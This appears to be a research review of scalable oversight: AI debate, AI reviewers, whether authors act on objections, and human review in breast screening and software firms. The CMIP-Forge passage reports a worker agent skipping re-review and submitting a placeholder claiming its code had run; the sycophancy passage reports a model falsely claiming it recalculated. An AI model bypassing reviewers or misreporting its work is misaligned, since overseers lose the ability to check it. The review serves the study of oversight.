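*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that debate can prevent premature agreement. People chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. People chose correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, they chose correctly 78% of the time. When AI models were the judges, their accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as lone advisers did.

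In that experiment, debate gave judges facts they had no other way to get. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models instead of people as judges. Debate again beat a lone adviser. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

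In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how assistants behave. When it argued alone, it was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly less willing to accept right ones.

The benefit of debate can depend on what people already believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but those with mainstream views benefited more.

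In the latest experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the study and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the people in each version started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again.

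Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41% to 58%, and went from 51% to 49% after a session with the adviser. The result is encouraging, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to the average. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

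Combining people's separate verdicts helped more than having them talk. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. This was a new analysis of the same people's answers, so it isn't independent confirmation. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. People, like AI agents, seem to have gained little from talking once they had read the arguments.

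These experiments with human judges presented the case for the wrong answer as fully as the case for the right one, so none of them resembles work with an assistant that is usually right. An opponent assigned to contradict such an assistant would usually be arguing against good advice, which is also the problem with an AI devil's advocate. A critic that is free to agree should do less harm, but Elasky and colleagues tested theirs only with AI judges.

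## Are sound objections acted on and false ones resisted?

Even a critic that is usually right is no use if the author ignores it, but an author who accepts every objection will spoil good work when the critic is wrong. AI authors make both mistakes, sometimes within the same system. In the main experiment on uptake (whether an objection changes the work it criticises), the agents that acted on more of the sound objections also gave in to more of the false ones. Authors therefore need a way to tell sound objections from false ones, and the most promising is evidence they can check.

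### A precise reviewer that the author ignored

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of working on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and another copy of the model checked the submitted answers against the known ones.

- **One attempt:** a single agent answers once.
- **Repeated attempts:** a single agent can submit up to three answers, with a hint after each failure.
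- **Pipeline:** a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The executor receives the criticism as a separate piece of advice.
- **Shared draft:** three peers discuss the problem and keep one current answer that all of them can see. They can submit it only if all three approve.

The pipeline and the peers could also submit up to three answers. The table counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

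| | Right in the end | Right on first submission | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| Repeated attempts | 78.8% | 57.4% | 48,000 |
| Pipeline | 85.2% | 72.8% | 400,000 |
| Shared draft | 89.2% | 78.6% | 616,000 |

The pipeline used about eight times as many tokens as the single agent with repeated attempts, and the peers used about 13 times as many. The extra tokens barely improved accuracy on the easiest problems but raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points on hard ones.

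The pipeline had the more precise reviewer, but its executor usually kept the answer that the reviewer had criticised:

| | Pipeline | Shared draft |
|---|---|---|
| Objections aimed at an answer that was wrong | 86% | 64% |
| Wrong answers that drew an objection (catch rate) | 75% | 87% |
| Sound objections that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Sound objections that led to a right answer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
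| Right answers that survived a false objection | 92% | 71% |

In one case, the pipeline's reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. The last row shows that resisting objections also had a benefit, since the executor seldom gave up a right answer when the reviewer wrongly objected, whereas the peers gave up more than a quarter of theirs.

An objection counted as sound whenever the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer had misdiagnosed the mistake. Some of the advice that the executor ignored may therefore have been useless.

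Uptake also explains only part of the difference in repairs. In response to 100 sound objections, the pipeline changed about 34 answers and got five of them right, while the peers changed about 94 and got 29 right. If the pipeline had changed 94 answers at the same success rate, it would have got only about 14 right.

### Making the author respond

The researchers then tested a version of the pipeline in which the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake fell from 33.6% to either 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures). The executor could satisfy the rule by writing the acknowledgment without changing its answer. A company that requires a written reply to every review comment could run into the same problem, because replying takes less effort than making a correction.

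In another version, the criticism appeared alongside the current answer in the executor's working text. Accuracy rose slightly, to 86.3%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that authors follow criticism more when they receive it more directly. But uptake was only about 23% to 25%, higher than with forced acknowledgement but lower than in the original pipeline, so greater uptake doesn't explain the gain over the original. The researchers suggest the change helped the executor solve some problems before they reached the point where uptake was counted.

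Giving the original pipeline more rounds of review also raised accuracy to 86.3%, but the share of correct answers that became wrong after a false objection rose from 8% to 18%.

### Why higher uptake may not be the cause

The peers' higher accuracy can't be credited to uptake alone, because the two arrangements also differ in who sees the draft, how long the agents discuss it, what they remember and who must approve it. Measured uptake also partly reflects these rules, since a peer can replace the shared draft during the approval stage, while the pipeline's reviewer has to wait for the executor to act.

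The peers also started with better drafts. The published rates imply that nearly two thirds of the pipeline's drafts were wrong when review began, compared with about half or fewer of the peers' drafts. The net gain during review (wrong answers corrected minus right answers made wrong, as a share of all drafts) was 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 with the shared draft. That difference of 0.9 points is much smaller than the gap of nearly six points in accuracy on the first submission, so most of the peers' advantage may have come from discussing the problem before they had a draft to review.

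A smaller rerun showed more clearly that an organisation judging these arrangements by how often authors follow sound advice can choose the less accurate one. On 835 of the problems, with Google's weaker Gemma 3 model, the peers acted on 74% of sound objections and the pipeline on 9%. Yet the pipeline got 65.6% of the problems right and the peers 58.7%, slightly below the 60.5% that one agent managed with repeated attempts.

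An author can also accept that an answer is wrong and replace it with another wrong answer. In Tanveer's experiment on olympiad problems, the model that reviewed its own work made 41 sound objections. Nine led to a right answer, 23 to a different wrong answer, and nine changed nothing. The reviewer from another model family made 27 sound objections, of which 12 led to a right answer and 12 to a different wrong one. Tanveer also cites earlier research in which 53% to 94% of revisions that followed a detected error were still wrong.

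The same experiment shows how an author that ignores criticism can make a bad reviewer look harmless. The self-reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The author kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. If it had changed all 18 and they had all become wrong, its final accuracy would have been 43% instead of 58%, below the 52% it achieved with no review.

### Correct code that reviewers broke

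*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of harm in a system that answers climate questions by analysing the output of climate simulations. A worker agent writes and runs the code, and two AI reviewers examine its methods. The reviewers come from different developers to make shared mistakes less likely. Each run prints basic statistics, such as the minimum, mean and maximum, and the worker is instructed to reject any criticism that these statistics contradict.

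Even so, the two reviewers sometimes invented the same physical constraint, and the worker changed correct code to satisfy them. The researchers consider this more dangerous than an ordinary coding error because it comes from a step meant to catch errors. When reviewers from two developers raise the same objection, they seem to confirm each other, so even a sensible author might give way. The paper's main text doesn't say how often this happened, so the case shows only that the failure is possible.

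In other cases, the worker acted on criticism that improved its analysis. For a question about El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific, it had ranked simulations by how closely their variations matched the historical record year by year. This penalized simulations that produced realistic variations at different times. After a reviewer criticized the method, the worker switched to a measure that ignored timing, which changed which simulations it selected.

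The same worker also bypassed its reviewers. In four of the seven demonstrations, it acknowledged a request for changes but finished without submitting the revised code for another review. In a fifth, it sent the reviewers a placeholder with a comment that the code had run successfully. Both reviewers rejected the placeholder, and the worker went straight to its final answer. The published results came from a real analysis it had run earlier, but the reviewers never approved the code for that analysis.

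A rule that holds back the final answer until the reviewers approve would prevent this kind of bypass. But when both reviewers are wrong, the worker would have no way to resist unless someone else could overrule the reviewers.

### How readily models give up right answers

Tests in which a user challenges a model's answer give some idea of how much the model defers to criticism. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned right answers under pushback 42% and 43% of the time. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because there are several wrong answers to switch to but only one right one. At these rates, challenging every answer would make a model less accurate if more than about a quarter of its first answers were right.

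*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models with plausible arguments for wrong answers. The models gave way more often on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. Experiments on mathematics, such as those above, may therefore understate how easily a reviewer could talk an author out of sound legal or business advice.

A model may change its answer without finding anything wrong with it. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether the result of a long calculation was larger or smaller than 93.5. It correctly answered "smaller", although it got the number itself wrong. It kept that answer when asked neutrally for a final one. But when the user said they were fairly confident the answer was wrong, the model said it had recalculated, showed no calculation, and switched to "larger".

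In one case from the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from a wrong answer towards the truth, so not every change of answer is deference.

### Reviewers that find faults in sound work

AI reviewers can raise many false objections, which authors then need to resist. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 228 pieces of chip-design code. Half contained a bug, and simulation had confirmed which half. Between them, the models missed 59 bugs and rejected correct code 325 times.

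| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-objection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

The first four models catch nearly every flaw, so a buyer comparing only catch rates would see little difference between them. If 20 of 100 drafts were flawed, at these rates Haiku 5.5 would raise about 19 sound objections and one or two false ones, while GPT-4.1 would raise about 20 sound objections and 47 false ones.

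Some reviewers invented requirements about timing or coding style that weren't in the specification, and others misapplied the rules of the programming language. A reviewer can also reject faulty code for an invented reason. Llama 3.3 flagged 74% of the buggy pieces of code but named the real bug in only 41%, so an author who followed its advice would often have fixed the wrong thing.

Asking an AI reviewer to explain its objections can make it raise more false ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short programs met a written requirement. On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct ones when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain each "no" and fix the program. With the longer instructions, it rejected four more faulty programs and 77 more correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false objections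 rose less, from 26% to 36%.

Jin and Chen's reviewers gave a verdict before explaining it, and Mahmud's results suggest this order matters. When three of the weaker reviewers had to write their reasons before their verdict, their accuracy rose by about eight percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the code step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected correct code less often.

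A reviewer that repeats its objection isn't necessarily right. Mahmud also had three models review each piece of code five times and took the majority verdict, which didn't improve accuracy. In over 90% of cases, all five verdicts were the same, so the models were making the same mistakes each time.

An objection's severity rating can also mislead. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers using a different model from the author rated 55% of their false findings as major or critical, compared with 28% for same-model reviewers. Some of the different-model reviewers also flagged real features or tools as nonexistent, perhaps because their training data did not cover them. The study counted any finding outside its list of planted errors as false, so some of the findings rated major or critical may have been real defects.

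### The arithmetic of compulsory objection

Some review procedures deliberately encourage fault-finding. *CR-Bench* (2026) tells one reviewer that its previous review probably missed important bugs. A company could go further and require an objection to every draft, as a devil's advocate would raise.

Suppose that 20 of 100 drafts are flawed. The reviewer objects to all 100, so 20 objections are right and 80 are wrong. Before the review, any given draft had a 20% chance of being flawed, and after the objection it still has a 20% chance. The general rule is:

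odds of a flaw after an objection = odds before × (share of flawed drafts that draw the objection ÷ share of sound drafts that draw it)

A reviewer who must object to everything has a catch rate and a false-objection rate of 100%, so an objection leaves the odds at 20 to 80. An objection from the reviewer in the earlier example, who has a catch rate of 50% and a false-objection rate of 10%, multiplies the odds by five.

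When a reviewer is required to object, an objection is not evidence that the draft is flawed, so the author can judge it only by its content. Acting on all 100 objections could spoil more drafts than it repaired, as in the earlier example of an advocate that opposes every answer, and ignoring them all would waste the review.

Now suppose the reviewer must attach evidence the author can check, such as an input that makes a program fail or a sales database figure that contradicts the report. It does this for 15 of the flawed drafts and, because of its own mistakes, seems to do it for four of the sound ones. Objections with evidence are then right 15 times out of 19. The author can deal with those first, but an author who ignores the other 81 objections will miss five real flaws.

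Without such a filter, people may stop reading objections. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl stopped rewarding reports of security bugs after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Requiring evidence

*Refute-or-Promote* also describes more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreeing that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had a security hole, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist.

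Reviewers that can run code seem to invent few faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), reviewers built on Claude 5.5 models rejected proposed software repairs 232 times, and in 216 of those reviews they showed an input and its result or a command they had run. They wrongly rejected 27 repairs, but only one of those rejections described a defect that did not occur, and the researchers could not verify two others. In 18 of the 27, the defect was real, but the project's official repair had it too.

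Evidence can therefore show that a defect exists without showing that it matters for the task. The study also didn't compare the same reviewers with and without a requirement to provide evidence, so their accuracy may come from better models rather than from the requirement.

Qiu and Gill come closest to such a comparison. Their reviews improved after new rules tied disagreements to evidence in the code, but they tested the rules on the same cases that had inspired them. Jin and Chen propose using the reviewer's own correction as evidence. Their filter runs the original program and the corrected one against a set of tests, so an author doesn't have to judge the objection by how convincing it sounds.

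A rule that objections must come with evidence works best where someone can run a test or look up a fact. A colleague who says a plan will upset customers may be right but have no evidence to attach. In such cases, a company could require the reviewer to say what observation would settle the question. It could then investigate the objection before changing the plan.

### Letting the reviewer find nothing

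A reviewer that is allowed to approve work can at least reserve its objections for drafts it thinks are flawed. Qiu and Gill told their reviewer to say so if the code looked correct. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was also free to agree, and it helped some judges without making them much more likely to reject correct solutions.

Permission to approve a draft is not enough by itself to prevent false objections. All of Mahmud's reviewers could answer "correct" or decline to give a verdict, but GPT-4.1 still rejected more than half of the correct code. None of these experiments gave one reviewer the same drafts with and without permission to approve them, so they can't show how many false objections the permission prevents.

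### Letting a third party decide

If the author and reviewer disagree, a third party could decide who is right. This can stop a stubborn author from dismissing sound objections and a mistaken reviewer from forcing changes to sound work, but only if the third party judges objections well. Suppose it upholds 80% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones. If 20 of the 100 compulsory objections are right and 80 are wrong, it would uphold 16 of each, so half of the changes it ordered would still be mistaken.

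Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a model that checks whether an AI code reviewer's comments fit the code they refer to. The model caught 85% of the invented comments, and 85% of the comments it flagged were invented. Elasky's judges decided between an author and a critic but were only about as accurate as the critic alone.

Pantiukhin and colleagues suggest an arbiter that would run small experiments when the worker and reviewers disagree. This would avoid the weakness of Elasky's judges, who mostly summarised the critic's claims, but the researchers had not yet built it. It also wouldn't have helped when the worker gave in to both reviewers, since by then nobody disagreed. To catch those cases, the arbiter would also have to check changes that everyone had accepted.

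### Objecting only when agreement comes too quickly

Córdova and colleagues built an AI facilitator that treated quick agreement as a reason to object. They tested its objections together with its other contributions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing of the objections helped.

The rule for updating the odds implies that quick agreement is a useful trigger only if groups agree quickly more often on flawed drafts than on sound ones. The opposite could easily be true, because people also agree quickly when the answer is obvious and right. Before adopting this trigger, a company could check its own records, comparing how long reviewers took to approve drafts that later proved faulty with how long they took to approve the rest.

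## Which review arrangements work in real workplaces, and at what cost?

Most of the experiments so far tested one safeguard at a time, often in a single sitting, but a workplace combines several and has to keep paying for them. The best field evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where radiologists used AI to decide which scans needed a second reader. They found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In software, the most detailed record comes from a company that doubled its output per developer while people reviewed a shrinking share of the work. Its usual quality measures showed no sudden decline, but weaker review could easily have effects that those measures don't capture.

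### Five arrangements and the failures they address

Suppose the staff of a company use AI to produce 100 drafts a week. The company could organise the review in several ways, alone or together:

| Arrangement | How it works | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Drafts that could do serious harm get more review than routine ones | Reviewers spread their attention too thinly |
| Second independent reader | Two people judge the same draft without seeing each other's verdict | One reviewer overlooks a flaw |
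| Separate approval | Someone other than the person who asked for the draft releases it | The requester wants the draft to be right |
| Planted errors | The company puts known mistakes into some drafts and counts how many the reviewers find | Reviewers approve by routine and nobody notices |
| Outcome feedback | Reviewers learn how the drafts they approved turned out | Reviewers never discover their own mistakes |

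Risk tiers depend on sorting drafts correctly, because a flawed draft in the lowest tier gets the least scrutiny. It is therefore unwise to let the model that wrote a draft also rate its risk. If the model has misread a contract, it may well rate its own summary as safe.

Separate approval suits cases like that of the manager who suggested a wrong explanation for falling sales. She is unlikely to question a report that supports her explanation, but a colleague in finance has no attachment to it. However, organisations can't assume that a second person will review the work at all. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, reports that most pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that people made with AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds of these pull requests came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and they were approved faster and with less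 scrutiny than even the core developers' work. Some may have been simple changes that needed little checking.

Planted errors let a company measure the catch rate directly, because it knows where the mistakes are. Airports use the method in baggage screening, where software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener it was a test. A precise estimate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer finds 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 27% to 73%, and with 50 out of 100 it runs from 40% to 60%. The result applies only to the kind of mistake the company planted, and someone has to remove the planted mistakes before the drafts go out.

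None of the workplace studies described here tests whether separate approval or planted errors reduce the acceptance of flawed AI work. Support for both comes from reasoning and the laboratory evidence.

Outcome feedback is valuable in principle, since the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to discount a bad adviser only when somebody told them the right answers. At work, though, reviewers tend to find out about their false objections sooner than about the flaws they missed. A radiologist who calls a woman back for more tests soon learns whether she has cancer, but one who wrongly clears a woman may not find out until she develops symptoms a year or two later, if at all. This imbalance could teach reviewers to object less than they should.

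### Sorting breast scans by risk

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. This is expensive and still misses cancers. The German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists there read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists.

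The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a cheaper arrangement in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading without AI or to the following procedure:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which came to 7.2% of the total.
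3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI had also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks at first and the radiologists had instructions to reveal them only at the end of their reading.
4. The radiologists also had instructions to recall every woman whose scan was in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless the AI's finding was obviously false. (To recall a woman is to call her back for more tests.)

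In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to determine which group's scans to read.

The AI-supported mammography screening procedure combines risk tiers, a second reader for the riskiest scans and a partial version of judging first. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection and workload results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

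| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-objection rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

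Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan.

MASAI is unusual in this field because it measured both error rates on a large scale in ordinary work. The catch rate rose by nearly seven percentage points (p = 0.031) with no increase in false objections, and the radiologists did 48,444 fewer readings.

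The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse than the old one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed narrowly.

The higher catch rate is also hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, judging by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm, and the catch rate would rise in either case. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

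The trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the risk tiers, the visible scores or the marks. Other studies kept the AI more separate. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, but any scan above a set risk score went to the joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader* reports that two radiologists plus this independent AI reader did better than conventional reading. According to Hernström and colleagues, studies in Sweden and Hungary found that one radiologist with AI detected 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it, compared with a 29% gain in MASAI. They suggest the difference may come from the software or from letting radiologists see the AI's information while they read.

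### Did the radiologists simply follow the AI?

The radiologists clearly didn't just follow the AI's alarms. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them and dismissed about 400 of 655 alarms. If they had accepted every alarm, false recalls would have risen sharply. The number of dismissals doesn't show whether they dismissed the right alarms, but the steady false-objection rate and the higher catch rate suggest that they sorted them fairly well.

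It is harder to tell whether they trusted the AI's low scores too much. More than nine in ten scans scored below 10, and each went to only one radiologist, who already knew the score. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence radiologists, and call this a "beneficial bias". Low scores should reduce false alarms, and high scores should reduce missed cancers. But a radiologist who trusts low scores too much will miss the cancers that the AI missed, as readers often did in the study AuntMinnie described.

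The interval cancers show that no such effect was large enough to make the whole procedure clearly worse. But their total reflects both the cancers the AI helped radiologists find and any it led them to overlook, so a good overall result could hide a smaller number of overlooked cancers. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could show the low scores to some radiologists and hide them from others. A screening programme could also mix in old scans that contain known cancers but received low scores, and count how many of those cancers its radiologists find.

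Other workplaces may not get the same result. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans, and in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment the least experienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead. The trial also covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine, and it didn't assess cost-effectiveness, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening*.

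Outcome feedback may also have helped in MASAI. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI, and perhaps trusted it more as they saw the test results of recalled women. But the trial did not randomize feedback, and the increase could be due to chance. If trust kept growing for years, it could also become overreliance.

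### A software company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. He chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. (To merge a pull request is to accept it into the program.)

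| | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row amounts to 2.09 times the level of early 2025, but AI doesn't account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for company-wide changes in each month. Their main estimate was an increase of about 1.5 times. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces.

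The reviewers could not keep up. The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical one was much longer. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

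The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. If they apply to the company's total, about nine times as many pull requests a month went without any human review by the end. Many of these may have been safe to leave to automation, and a reviewer who approves silently may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Still, the company's capacity for detailed human review seems to have stayed fairly fixed while AI increased the amount of work.

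### Can merge and revert rates reveal weaker review?

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate declined only slightly. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature.

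The merge rate is a poor test of review because it depends on both the quality of the work and the strictness of the reviewers. Worse code would lower the rate and laxer reviewers would raise it, so the two could cancel out. Reviewers also seldom need to reject a change outright. They often ask for a correction and then approve the new version, so a change can be merged whether they caught its flaw or missed it.

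Reverts are more informative because they come after approval, but somebody has to notice the flaw first:

share of changes reverted = share merged with a serious flaw × share of those flaws that somebody notices and reverts

Suppose 4% of merged changes have a serious flaw and developers revert half of those flawed changes, so the revert rate is 2%. Weaker review then raises the share of flawed changes to 8%. If fewer people know the code well and developers revert only a quarter of the flawed changes, the revert rate is still 2%. This is a realistic worry, since He and colleagues cite research in which AI tools weakened developers' understanding of their code.

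Rapid growth can also hide a problem for a while, because the company's revert rate compares the reverts in a period with all the pull requests in that period, including new ones whose flaws have not yet come to light. Some flaws never lead to a revert, because developers fix them in a later change or because they only make the code harder to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and maintenance costs of this kind.

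To find out whether its review had weakened, the company could ask experienced developers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes from before and after the increase, without telling them which period each change came from. It could also plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Either method would take time from developers who already have too much to review, but a few dozen changes a month would be a small fraction of the total.

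### What field studies of AI reviewers have measured

AI systems reviewed 84% of the company's pull requests by the end, but He and colleagues did not measure how many flaws they caught. AI reviewers differed enormously in quality in Mahmud's laboratory tests, so we can learn little from the fact that an AI reviewed a change unless we know how good that reviewer is.

Other field studies mostly count who reviewed what. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises several of them. One found that many AI-written pull requests received no review, that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest, and that people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. Another analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. At He's company, AI-written changes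 took no more rounds, but they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Reviewing AI-written code therefore seems to take somewhat more effort, though the extra effort took a different form in each study.

Automation is also spreading to the replies to reviewers' comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which Google developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of these comments. When one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third corrects it, the person who gives final approval may release code that nobody has read closely. None of this research measured how often such approvals were mistaken.

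### What the EU's AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

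Awareness of agreement bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require an organisation to test its overseers with known errors, so a company could comply on paper while its staff approved nearly everything.

The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, like fingerprint locks. EU or national law can also lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match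 can do great harm, if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

This is a second-reader rule, with the usual weakness that both people examine the same match proposed by the same system, so a misleading resemblance may fool them both. The word "separately" suggests that each should do their own check, but the Act doesn't require that the first person's verdict be hidden from the second. An organisation that wanted independent judgements would have to hide it. The rule also does nothing about people the system fails to identify.

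These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include biometric identification. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. Those products include medical devices, so software like Transpara would probably fall under the later date.

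### The case against more review

Review makes people wait. Before the increase in volume at He's company, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took about 63 hours or more. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall times did recover, but mainly because fewer pull requests went through detailed review. A company that adds a compulsory review without adding reviewers should expect either a longer queue or quicker, shallower reviews.

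A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful. In the earlier example, two reviewers with independent errors each caught 50% of the flaws and together caught 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and their catch rates fall to 30%, together they will catch only 51%, about as many as one careful reviewer, for twice the work. If their rates fall below about 29%, they will catch fewer flaws than one careful reviewer. None of the field studies here measured this effect. It could explain why silent approvals grew alongside AI review at He's company, but so could overwork.

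Telling reviewers when they are solely responsible for a case might help. In the MASAI trial, a single radiologist was responsible for most of the scans, and the results were at least as good as with two. The AI's support may have made up for the lack of a second radiologist, so the trial doesn't show that one radiologist without AI would do as well as two.

Even when responsibility is clear, reviewers can start approving work routinely, and they may lose the skill to judge it themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' rate of detecting growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, people who serve as the final check on an AI system may become worse at checking by working with the system.

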